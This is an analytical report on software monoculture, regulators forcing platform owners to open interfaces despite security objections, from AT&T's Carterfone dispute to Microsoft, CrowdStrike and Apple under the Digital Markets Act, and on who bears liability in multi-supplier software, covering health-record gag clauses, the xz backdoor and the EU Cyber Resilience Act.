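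"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" recommended that governments make Microsoft publish the interfaces of Windows and Office, and that they let no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. Its publisher, a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, said that the seven security specialists who wrote the paper had reached their conclusions independently.

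Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, patches and surrounding networks. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. He also thought that one operating system run by experts is safer than two run by less expert staff, and that a network with several systems is open to attacks on any of them.

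His last objection is right for a single firm but not for an industry. If a firm ran all ten products in the example, and a failure in any one would let an attacker in, its yearly risk would rise from 1% to 9.6%. An industry in which each firm picks one product gets the protection in the table without that added risk. The proposed 50% cap applied to whole industries and governments, so they could have met it without any single office running two systems. The cap would have been a modest improvement, since a flaw could still have disabled half the industry at once.

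Schneier accepted that computers must share protocols to communicate, and thought it was good for different makers to implement the same protocol separately. An open standard makes this possible, because customers can switch makers without losing the ability to connect. Microsoft's separately written web server, for example, worked with the same browsers as servers that used OpenSSL but was not affected by the Heartbleed bug.

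Heartbleed was a coding mistake, but Geer (2018), in *Haste, Waste and Choice*, described it as a failure among products that were vulnerable because they complied with a standard. That description fits KRACK well. Modbus is similar because any controller that follows the original standard accepts commands without checking who sent them.

Reusing code can undo the benefit of having many suppliers, even when the standard is sound. A complicated standard is expensive to implement in full, and a free or licensed implementation is usually available, so competing makers often end up with the same code. Geer and Corman, in *Almost Too Big to Fail*, cite estimates that at least 90% of modern applications consist mostly of third-party components. Shared code is why the UPnP flaws of 2013 affected products from 1,500 vendors. According to Umbelino, more than 500 makers of industrial hardware use the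 same CODESYS software to run their controllers, and a recently disclosed vulnerability in it could have let an attacker take over equipment from many of them.

A standard reduces uniformity when several makers write their own implementations and customers divide their purchases among them. Counting brands does not show whether this has happened. A water company that buys controllers from three suppliers to reduce its risk may get the same CODESYS software in all three, and the suppliers may not be able to tell the company this. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, Geer warned that the worst uniformity had moved from Windows to small devices that could not be updated remotely, and that even their makers might not know exactly what had gone into a given model.

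## Security objections to opening an interface by order

Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the interfaces of Windows. An interface's owner facing such an order often replies that it would endanger the system. The owner may be right, but also has a commercial reason to say so, since the companies asking for access are usually competitors. A regulator therefore has to decide who must prove the danger and who judges the proof. American and European authorities have settled this differently for telephones, Windows and the iPhone.

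### Harm to the telephone network

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, long forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. One early target was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued at Federal Communications Commission (FCC) hearings in 1950 that the cup distorted speech, so anyone in the country might receive a poor call from somebody using one. The FCC accepted this argument. In 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

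AT&T rewrote its rule in 1957 but kept a ban on devices that linked its lines to other communication systems. The Carterfone, which Thomas Carter of Dallas sold from 1959, linked them to two-way radios. An operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, and a voice-controlled switch turned on the radio whenever the caller spoke. Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them, while telephone companies warned customers that using one could bring penalties. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the technical questions to the FCC.

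AT&T told the FCC that it was responsible for the system and so needed absolute control over every part of it. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of such equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but still thought a general ban on outside devices reasonable, because he feared that others could seriously damage the network.

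The commissioners went further in the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), striking down the whole ban because nobody had adequately shown that the telephone companies needed to exclude harmless devices. The companies argued that they had not known the Carterfone was harmless, but the commissioners called this irrelevant because the companies had barred it regardless of its effect. AT&T could still exclude harmful devices and set reasonable standards for the rest. The Supreme Court of California later took the decision to mean that a ban required actual or at least probable harm, not just possible harm.

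In practice AT&T kept much of its control. History of Computer Communications recounts that AT&T's new rules let customers connect their own equipment from 1 January 1969, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied, even if the equipment was safe. Customers also could not use their own dialling equipment, even if it was harmless. Opponents complained that AT&T was again assuming harm in advance, which the Carterfone decision had called unreasonable. The FCC dismissed their requests to suspend or reject the rules, but left them free to try again.

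In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel advising the FCC concluded that uncontrolled connection could do damage through hazardous voltages, overly strong signals, electrically unbalanced lines and faulty dialling signals. It also concluded that a programme of standards and certification could protect the network in place of AT&T's devices.

A dispute in 1974 supported the panel on both points. The Phonemate Corporation wanted to sell a battery-powered answering machine, and AT&T insisted on its own protective device. The FCC argued the case on the assumption that four batteries could not hurt the network. But History of Computer Communications reports that the machine had a design fault that could hurt the network in some circumstances. Testing could have shown that AT&T was wrong to presume the Carterfone dangerous and that the FCC was wrong to presume the Phonemate safe.

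The FCC adopted an admission test, a check that a product must pass before it may connect, in 1975. The courts upheld it in 1977 after state regulators challenged it. The rules, known as Part 68, define harm as any of four things:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to the company's equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
- worse service for people other than the user and the other party to the call

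The last item excludes the harm that AT&T had alleged against the Hush-A-Phone. Under Part 68, a bad telephone may not be kept off the network merely because it annoys the people its owner calls.

A manufacturer tested its product against published limits and sent the results to the FCC. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) provides for public notice of each application, comments from others, approval or denial, revocation of approval, and changes to a product after registration. Customers could plug registered equipment into the wall without any device from AT&T. If the equipment caused harm, the telephone company could temporarily cut off service, but it had to give the customer a chance to fix the fault and tell them how to complain to the FCC.

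The FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) transferred publication of the technical criteria and the database of approved products to an industry council, and ended the agency's direct role in approving equipment. The FCC kept its enforcement powers and a procedure for reviewing the council's work. This is indirect evidence that registered equipment had caused little trouble, since the agency would have been unlikely to step back from a failing programme. Opening the interface took a long time, however. Carter had begun selling his device about 18 years before the courts upheld Part 68.

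### What Microsoft could withhold

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for abusing its monopoly in personal computer operating systems. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) ended the federal case and required Microsoft to disclose the programming interfaces that its own add-on products, such as Internet Explorer, used to work with Windows. Microsoft also had to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers.

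The judgment did not require Microsoft to disclose parts of an interface or protocol if doing so would compromise the security of "a particular installation or group of installations" of certain systems, including anti-virus, encryption, authentication and anti-piracy systems. It also exempted anything that a government agency lawfully told the company to keep secret.

For interfaces related to the same kinds of system, Microsoft could also set conditions for licensees. An applicant had to have no history of software piracy, a reasonable business need, and a business that met Microsoft's objective standards of authenticity and viability. It also had to pay an outside tester approved by Microsoft to check that its program followed Microsoft's specifications. A company could probably meet these conditions, but a volunteer open-source project would have had trouble showing that it was a viable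 business.

The Register (2002) objected that Microsoft could use the security exception as a pretext to withhold practically any interface. The early record does not support this concern. Carlson (2002) reported in *Microsoft Touts Antitrust Compliance* that Microsoft was offering 113 protocols and 272 interfaces and withholding two items, about 0.5% of the total. These were an interface to the feature that protects Windows system files and a protocol for signing data sent over a network.

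The count of two withheld items comes from Microsoft itself and dates from August 2002, when the court was still deciding whether to impose stricter terms, so Microsoft had good reason to be restrained. The count is also a poor measure of the items' importance, because one missing protocol can prevent a rival product from working at all. Still, a company that intended to use the security exception as a pretext would probably have withheld more than two.

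Microsoft initially decided what to withhold, but others could check its decisions. The judgment set up a committee of three software experts, one chosen by the governments, one by Microsoft and the third by the first two. They had an office at Microsoft's headquarters, could read its source code and interview its staff, and investigated complaints. But they could make no public statements, and nobody could use their findings as evidence in court. Competitors could complain to them or to Microsoft's compliance officer, but only the governments could go to court to enforce the judgment.

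The larger problem was the quality of what Microsoft did disclose. The judgment was due to expire in 2007, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia extended parts of it, mainly because Microsoft was slow to produce accurate documentation of its protocols. The court revised the judgment again in its *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009), and the last provisions lapsed in 2011. Documentation that is too poor to use can keep an interface closed even if the owner never invokes a security exception.

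### The 2009 commitments and the CrowdStrike outage

In Europe the dispute extended to the Windows kernel, where a program's failure can crash the whole computer. Security companies had long modified the kernel to watch for malicious programs. In 2005 and 2006 Microsoft prepared to block such modifications in Vista, the next version of Windows. Symantec and McAfee protested, and Symantec took its complaint to the European Commission.

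Microsoft kept the block but gave the security companies documented interfaces to the kernel. Ben Fathi, a Microsoft executive, said in Computerwoche's *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard* that the company accepted outsiders extending the kernel through supported interfaces but objected to their altering the kernel itself, because each new version of Windows then broke their products. CRN's *Microsoft Releases Vista Kernel APIs To Rival Security Firms* quotes the company as saying that the new interfaces did not weaken the protection.

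Three years later, as part of settling a European antitrust case, Microsoft (2009) made a broader commitment to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and make them available to rival security products. If publishing an interface openly would create a security risk, Microsoft would instead give security companies access under a free licence. The American judgment allowed Microsoft to withhold dangerous material altogether, but the European commitment only allowed it to choose who received the material, much as some AI developers first offer their most capable models to vetted users. Licensees could enforce the agreements themselves, in court or through arbitration.

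On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a security product that runs partly in the Windows kernel. About 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair the affected computers individually because the machines could not stay on long enough to download a correction.

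A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the 2009 agreement legally barred the company from walling off Windows the way Apple had walled off its own system. The business newsletter Stratechery largely agreed, arguing that regulators had stopped Microsoft from making a change the company had known for two decades was necessary. The Internet Governance Project (2024) described mandated openness as a trade-off between security and ease of market entry.

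The Commission rejected the blame. Its spokesperson said that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats and had never raised security concerns with the Commission, before or after the outage (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). *How Microsoft is abusing the CrowdStrike outage to its advantage*, in the German magazine it-daily, argued that the agreement did not prevent Microsoft from building an interface outside the kernel.

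The text of the undertaking supports the critics. Microsoft promised rivals the interfaces that its own security products use, and the text does not mention the kernel. If Microsoft had moved its own products out of the kernel and offered everyone the same replacement, rivals would have had no claim to more, but it could not exclude them while staying in the kernel itself. Microsoft could also end the undertaking after ten years, on a year's notice. If it was still bound in 2024, that was therefore partly its own choice, though withdrawing might have brought new antitrust trouble.

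There is some evidence on the other side. Computer Weekly's *Why is CrowdStrike allowed to run in the Windows kernel?* reports a claim by David Plummer, a former Windows developer, that according to his sources Microsoft had designed a safer interface for security products but dropped it because of the 2009 commitments. The article also reports that CrowdStrike's software is understood to have caused a similar problem in April 2024 on Linux servers, to which none of Microsoft's European commitments applied. Apple's computers were not affected by the July crash because Apple gives security products the information they need through an interface outside the kernel.

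Shutting out Microsoft's rivals would not have removed the danger of many computers failing at once, because Microsoft can also ship a bad update, and its updates reach every Windows computer. McAfee made this point in 2006. Stratechery accepted it but thought Microsoft had more reason than anyone to avoid such a mistake.

Microsoft already required makers of kernel drivers to put them through a series of checks before it signed them. *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) describes these checks, which include feeding the driver malformed input. But CrowdStrike's driver also loaded new content files, often several times a day, and these did not go through Microsoft's checks, so the driver's behaviour could change after Microsoft had signed it. CrowdStrike later traced the crash to an update that relied on 21 pieces of data when the program supplied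 only 20, which made the driver try to read invalid memory.

Microsoft has since built the kind of interface its critics asked for. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the company released the Windows endpoint security platform on 17 November 2026. The platform lets security products watch and block activity on a computer without running their own code in the kernel. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to adopt it by the end of the year, and CrowdStrike in early 2027. Microsoft's Defender is due to use it in a preview version at about the same time, so the company will depend on the interface it offers to others.

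The new platform took 28 months from the outage, and it does not close the kernel. CrowdStrike describes it as an addition to its existing kernel protection. Microsoft has separately tightened the rules for kernel access. Neowin's *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* reports that in April 2026 Windows began to block an old class of drivers that outside certificate authorities had vouched for. The new platform is good evidence that the Commission was right about what Microsoft could do, but weaker evidence of whether Microsoft would have done it without the outage.

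### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(7) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large platform companies, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to give other companies the same access to their operating systems' features that their own products and services have, free of charge. A gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate". The gatekeeper must justify them, so the burden of proof is on the owner, as it was after the Carterfone decision.

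The Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023. A year later it opened the first proceedings to specify what Apple must do (Kirkwood, 2024, *Digital Markets Act Roundup*). On 19 March 2025 it adopted two decisions. One covered nine iPhone features that watches, headphones and other connected devices rely on, such as showing notifications and pairing automatically with a nearby device. The other governed how Apple handles developers' requests, including access to technical documentation and a predictable timetable for answers.

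Apple objected to the decisions on commercial, privacy and security grounds. It said they forced it to give new features away to competitors and slowed its work in Europe. When it challenged them in court in May 2025, it said companies had asked for the content of users' notifications and a full history of the Wi-Fi networks stored on users' phones. Such a history could show which clinics or hotels someone had visited. Apple had earlier singled out Meta, which it said had made 15 requests for wide access. Meta answered that Apple raised privacy concerns whenever regulators challenged its conduct.

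The Commission answered that it was applying the law, which already lets Apple protect the system where it can justify doing so. This answer deals well with risks that a safeguard can reduce, for example by asking the user's permission, but less well with Apple's worry about who receives the data. A rival's watch may need the same notifications as an Apple watch, but a user who trusts Apple with them may have good reason not to trust the other company, which may be less careful with them.

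In reply to a reader, the Internet Governance Project raised a harder objection: a platform cannot know in advance what vulnerabilities an ordered interface will create. If the law requires proof of a specific danger, an owner may have to open the interface before finding the flaw. But this uncertainty applies to any new interface, including those Apple builds for its own devices. Apple also knows its own system, so it is better placed than the applicants to find such dangers.

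Apple can also leave a feature out of its European products, an option AT&T lacked. In September 2025 it said it was holding back several features, including live translation through its AirPods, because it had not found a secure way to offer them to other companies' devices. Live translation reached the EU a few months later, so at least in that case the obstacle was temporary. In July 2026 Apple and the Commission were discussing how to unblock the launch of Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, according to Europa Press' *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"* (2026). Such a delay gives the owner leverage that courts cannot easily review, since no rule obliges a company to sell a feature.

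On 8 July 2026, Apple lost its court challenge to the gatekeeper rules for the iPhone's operating system and its App Store. iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reports that the court also dismissed separate claims about iMessage. In August, Apple announced new European terms, effective 1 October, which replaced its per-install charge with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store. The European Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Apple carried it out.

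Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) notes that apps from other stores or the web must still pass Notarization, Apple's own security review. This partly answers the usual warning about unvetted apps, but it leaves Apple reviewing products that compete with its own.

Browser engines, the software that turns web pages into what users see, are another point of conflict. A flaw in an engine can expose a phone to any malicious website. Every iPhone browser used to run on Apple's engine, but Apple now allows others in the EU. Its published conditions require an engine to pass 90% of one standard set of web tests and 80% of another, and its maker to commit to fixing vulnerabilities promptly. *Coalition Urges EU Action on Apple's iOS Browser Rules* (Levytam, 2026) reported that a coalition including Mozilla and Shopify was still asking the Commission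 on 23 November 2026 to enforce the law against Apple's engine rules.

### Choices in designing an admission test

Each of these arrangements let the owner refuse something on safety grounds. They differed in how precisely they described the danger and in who could challenge a refusal.

| Arrangement | Harm that justified a restriction | Who checked the product | Way to challenge the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
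| AT&T's protective devices, 1969 | Any harm AT&T foresaw | Nobody, since every product needed the device | Complaint to the FCC |
| Part 68, upheld in 1977 | Four listed harms | The maker tested it and the FCC approved it | Complaint to the FCC |
| US judgment on Microsoft, 2002 | A compromise of listed security systems | A tester approved by Microsoft | Complaint to the expert committee, while only governments could sue |
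| Microsoft's undertaking, 2009 | An undefined "security risk" from open publication | No check specified | Court or arbitration |
| Apple under the Digital Markets Act | A threat to the system's integrity | Apple | Complaint to the Commission, or court |

A defined list of harms does most to prevent abuse of security objections, because it settles in advance which objections count. AT&T could stretch "harm" to include an unpleasant telephone call until Part 68 ruled that out. But a list can become outdated. The four harms in Part 68 are mostly electrical and easy to measure, whereas the danger in handing over a person's notifications depends on what the recipient does with them later. A regulator can still name such harms, but it will need rules about the recipient's conduct as well as tests of its product.

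The tester should not be the owner or someone the owner can dismiss. Part 68 met this condition, but Apple's Notarization does not. The owner usually knows the system best, however, so an outside tester may miss a danger that the owner's engineers would see. The committee created by the American judgment on Microsoft, whose members could read the source code, is a partial solution. A similar body with permission to publish its findings would have been more useful to competitors and the public.

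Publishing the test lets a small maker find out cheaply whether its product will pass, and lets others see whether the owner applies the same limits to its own products. It also helps cheats, as the Volkswagen case showed, so a regulator needs unannounced checks on products already in use. The CrowdStrike outage is another reason for such checks, since an honest maker can also change a product after it passes. Part 68's rules for changes to registered equipment worked when a telephone might stay the same for years. Security software that changes several times a day needs a standing requirement, such as sending each update to a small group of machines first.

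An appeal is useful only if it is quick. AT&T's customers could complain to the FCC from 1969, but they had to use AT&T's protective devices for most of the next decade. Part 68 helped by dividing the burden of proof. A maker had to show that its product met the limits, but not that it was safe in every respect. A telephone company did not have to wait for an accident before asking for a test, but if it objected to a registered product, it had to point to harm the product had actually caused.

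## Who answers for a fault in a system with many makers

Under Part 68, a telephone company could usually trace harm to one registered product with one maker. Products now often contain parts from many suppliers, so it can be unclear who should answer for a failure.

### Anderson's smartcard

Anderson used the smartcard, the kind of chip found in bank cards, to show how responsibility spreads across companies. One firm designs the chip and another manufactures it, using components licensed from several specialists. Other companies supply an operating system, a layer that runs applications, an encryption library and protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The company that assembles the card and the customer who orders it then add their own programs.

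An attacker may be able to extract secrets from a card by making its chip miscalculate. The attack's success can depend on how hardware and software from several suppliers interact, so each supplier can argue that its own part was sound. Anderson observed that many suppliers try to shift liability to others in the supply chain, and that obscure proprietary designs make this easier. He thought a European law on electronic signatures made the problem worse by holding the cardholder liable for security failures, which gave everyone else a reason to prefer closed designs. Blame for many Windows flaws was easier to assign because Microsoft supplied the operating system, the main office programs and often the web server and database.

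Anderson's example combines many makers with secret designs. Open standards bring in more makers but leave less of the design secret.

Divided responsibility also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing €1 million of damage, and any one of five suppliers could remove it for €40,000. The expected damage is €100,000, so a firm that bore the whole loss would pay for the fix. If the five suppliers split the loss equally, each expects to lose €20,000, and none has reason to spend €40,000 alone. If the seller of the finished product bears the loss, it can pay one of the suppliers to fix the flaw, provided it knows who they are and what their parts do.

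Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, and illustrate it with banking. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, perhaps because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes, but it suggests that spending on security does less good when the spender does not bear the losses.

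### Contracts that silenced hospitals

A single vendor is easy to name, but its contract may free it from liability and bar customers from describing what went wrong. Anderson and Moore wrote that software vendors had so far managed to shed most of the risk of their products. Vendors can also play down a public flaw. Anderson recalled that some vendors told customers his team's published attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing.

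Courts can also stop people from reporting flaws. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The three published their findings in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

The best-documented case of contracts restricting disclosure concerns American electronic health records, which hospitals use to keep patients' notes and order drugs. AMIA (2010), the professional association for medical informatics, reported that some vendors made hospitals pay for malpractice and injury claims even when the hospital had not caused the harm. Some also required buyers to accept policies that limited what they could disclose.

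The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, criticised these contracts in 2011. The National Academies chapter *A Shared Responsibility for Improving Health IT Safety* explains that screenshots can show how a product endangered a patient, but that users might fear a lawsuit for sharing them. The Institute's report also criticised "hold-harmless" clauses, which let vendors escape responsibility for defects in their software. The Institute's committee believed that such restrictions contributed significantly to the gaps in knowledge about patient safety.

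Vendors said the language mostly protected their intellectual property. But David Classen, who co-wrote the 2011 report, told Politico that insiders regarded the confidentiality and intellectual property clauses as the biggest barriers to reporting harm, according to MedCity News.

Khairat, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, asked informatics professionals whether they could publish screenshots of their systems with the results of usability tests. Of 126 respondents, 63% said no, 21% said they could do so freely, 7% needed permission and 9% did not know. One hospital's chief informatics officer said the vendor had a document setting out the limits on screenshots, but he was not allowed to share it.

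Only about 4% of the 3,000 people Khairat and colleagues approached took part, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also reported what they believed about their contracts, which they may have misread. But for safety, those beliefs matter as much as the contracts, because a doctor who expects a lawsuit will keep quiet whatever the contract allows.

### The 2020 ban on gag clauses

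The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, required makers of health record systems to let other systems exchange data with theirs and to stop restricting what users said about their products. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) put both duties into a rule in 2020. The rule has force because doctors and hospitals had to use certified systems to receive federal incentive payments, and a vendor that enforces a contract clause restricting what users may say, where the rule forbids it, risks losing its certification.

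ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) lists six protected subjects: usability, interoperability, security, users' experiences, the vendor's business practices in exchanging data, and how people have used the product. Vendors may not restrict reports of hazards to government agencies, accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations, even if the reports contain confidential information.

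Vendors may set some limits on what people share with other audiences, such as a medical journal or the press. They can forbid altering a screenshot beyond resizing or annotating it, and sharing more images than the point requires. If a screen cuts off the name of a drug, one image may be enough. ONC (2020) extended the protection to video, which can show problems that a still image cannot, such as a long delay when a doctor enters an order.

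Vendors can still keep source code, algorithms and design documents confidential outside the specially protected reports. A doctor can therefore show that a system displayed the wrong dose but may not be able to publish the reason. The rule also allows vendors to sue over false statements or copyright, so some fear of lawsuits probably remains. Because the rule covers only communication, a hold-harmless clause can survive, and a hospital that is free to describe a defect may still have to pay for the harm.

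Evidence of the rule's effect is scarce. The survey by Khairat and colleagues predates the rule, and no comparable survey seems to have followed. Vendors had to remove forbidden clauses only when they next changed or renewed a contract, but from 2021 they had to tell customers every year that they would not enforce those clauses. A new survey could at least show whether users had heard that the clauses would not be enforced.

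The ban appears to have survived a recent round of deregulation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the 60 technical certification criteria but did not list the communications rule among the conditions to change. The final rule of October 2026 cut only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

Authorities have also pursued vendors directly. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines misconduct allegations that ended in settlements. In the best-known case, eClinicalWorks agreed in 2017 to pay $155 million. The Justice Department alleged that the company, like Volkswagen, had built its product around a known test. It had allegedly typed the 16 drug codes used in the certification test directly into its software, which passed even though it could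 not look up any other code in the standard way. The case began with a technician who had worked on the software for New York City. Deciding whom to sue was easy because one company had written the software and vouched for it.

### OpenSSL and the cost of free code

Open-source software often has no company behind it. Its licences usually disclaim all liability. Proprietary licences tend to do the same, but a commercial vendor might lose customers over a fault. Volunteers owe their users nothing and can stop work at any time.

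Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had one full-time developer, and most of its income came from consulting for companies that wanted particular features. In April 2014, within weeks of the bug's disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced a fund for neglected projects, with money from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. One of its first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The companies could evidently have afforded this earlier, but nobody had required them to pay, and each could use the code without paying.

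Anderson and Moore write that where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, those who gain most per unit of effort contribute the most, while the rest free-ride by contributing little.

*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Harvard Business School researchers estimate companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million. The Linux Foundation supports many projects and does not spend all its income on maintenance, so these figures show that money reaches open source unevenly, but not how well any one project is staffed.

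### The xz backdoor

xz is a data-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. For years one Finnish developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it without pay. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful corrections. In 2022 other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, including releases. The complaining accounts had little other history, and investigators later suspected that they were part of the same operation.

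In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz containing a backdoor. On affected servers, the backdoor would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard service for remote logins.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor while testing the database's performance. He noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported it publicly on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had mainly reached test versions of Linux, and distributors withdrew it quickly.

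Nobody was responsible for the whole path the attacker used. OpenSSH, the login software, did not itself use xz, but some Linux distributors had modified it to work with another system component, which loaded the xz library. This resembles Anderson's smartcard, except that all the parts were open, so Freund could follow the problem from one project to the next without anyone's permission. But openness had not helped anyone notice the backdoor earlier, because Jia Tan had hidden it in files that reviewers had little reason to read.

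The backdoor also illustrates Anderson and Moore's distinction between work that benefits from everyone's combined effort, such as testing, and work that depends on the least careful participant, such as writing safe code. Extra contributors improve the testing, but each could also let a flaw in. An employer would normally have checked Jia Tan's identity, and could have sued or dismissed an employee who did the same. Such safeguards can fail, and unauthorised code remained in Juniper's proprietary firewalls for about three years. But Juniper was there to disclose the problem and answer to its customers, while xz had only an exhausted volunteer to answer for it.

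### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the company that puts a finished product on the market. It covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or network, except in some sectors that have their own rules. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

From then on, a manufacturer must assess the security of a new product before selling it, and must fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. It must also take care over the parts it buys or downloads, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This duty should reduce free-riding on repairs, though it does not oblige companies to fund maintenance.

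The Act also requires a manufacturer to keep a software bill of materials, a list that covers at least the direct components of its product. In the affected Linux systems, xz reached the login software indirectly, so a list of only that software's direct components would have omitted it. Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications come without a bill of materials, and that one would not show whether anyone still maintains each part.

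The Act treats people who publish code differently according to their role:

| Role | Main duties | Largest fine for breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Secure design, checks on components, fixes, reports | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reports | None |
| Person who shares code outside any commercial activity | None | None |

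A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. Lawmakers created this category after open-source groups objected that early drafts could make volunteers liable for code they gave away. A steward must have a policy for handling vulnerabilities, so a steward for xz would have given its users somewhere to turn. But one person ran xz, and such projects fall outside the category.

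### Reporting since September 2026

Under a part of the Act that took effect early, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. Until then, disclosure had relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines for manufacturers, who must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a correction becomes available or, for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour notice. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single online platform to ENISA and the responsible national security team, which normally passes them on to its counterparts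 wherever the product is sold.

*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that the Act counts a vulnerability as exploited only when there is reliable evidence that someone has abused it without the system owner's permission. A flaw that the maker finds in its own testing does not count. The volunteers who maintain PHP therefore owed no report as manufacturers for the flaws of October 2026, but a company selling a product that contained PHP would have owed one if it had learned of a successful attack on that product.

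The Act's reporting duty requires a manufacturer to explain a failure, but the Act does not require it to fix one until December 2027. The final report on a vulnerability is due only after a correction exists, so a manufacturer that never corrects the vulnerability may never have to file that report. Products sold before December 2027 remain subject to the reporting duty but generally not to the new design and repair requirements, unless the manufacturer substantially changes the products.

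A register of exploited flaws could also be dangerous, because some of the flaws will not have a fix yet. Anderson noted that the US government preferred makers of some products to report flaws to the authorities first, so that police or intelligence agencies could use them for a while. The Act provides only limited protection. National teams can delay passing a report on in exceptional circumstances, but the first team still receives it, and the manufacturer has no veto.

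Early experience has mostly been of a rushed start. In late June 2026 companies had a deadline but almost no practical guidance, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published Step-by-Step Single Reporting Platform Instructions on 31 July 2026* (2026). The main instructions arrived six weeks before the reporting duty began, and a glossary of the form's fields arrived six days before. Companies could not practise on the platform beforehand because it opened on the day the duty took effect. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed that it was running three days later. Little has emerged since about how many reports companies have filed or what the authorities have done with them.

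ENISA also gave open-source stewards unclear directions. Its factsheet says the Act already requires them to report, while its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says they must report "once applicable". The second wording fits the Act better, because the article on stewards takes effect with the rest in December 2027.

### Whether responsibility moves to the seller

A product built from open components can still have an accountable maker if the law holds whoever sells it responsible. A separate EU directive on defective products applies this approach to compensation, letting people injured by a product claim from its manufacturer even if the defect came from free code. The unpaid author of that code is not liable. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawmakers face a similar choice about who is responsible when companies modify downloadable AI models.

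This approach deals with the problem in Anderson's smartcard example, because the injured person does not have to work out which supplier was at fault. The seller can then try to recover the cost from its suppliers. Open components can make the seller's job easier, since its engineers can examine and repair the code themselves. With a closed component, such as the CODESYS software in many industrial controllers, the seller may have to rely on the supplier's word and their contract.

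Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance against liability for its software, because many customers use the same program and one flaw can produce many claims at once. Their objection applies to any plan for making vendors liable. Smaller sellers would be in a worse position, and some might avoid free components or demand guarantees that volunteers cannot give. Capped fines, like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, are easier for a company to plan for than unlimited claims, but they do not compensate anyone.

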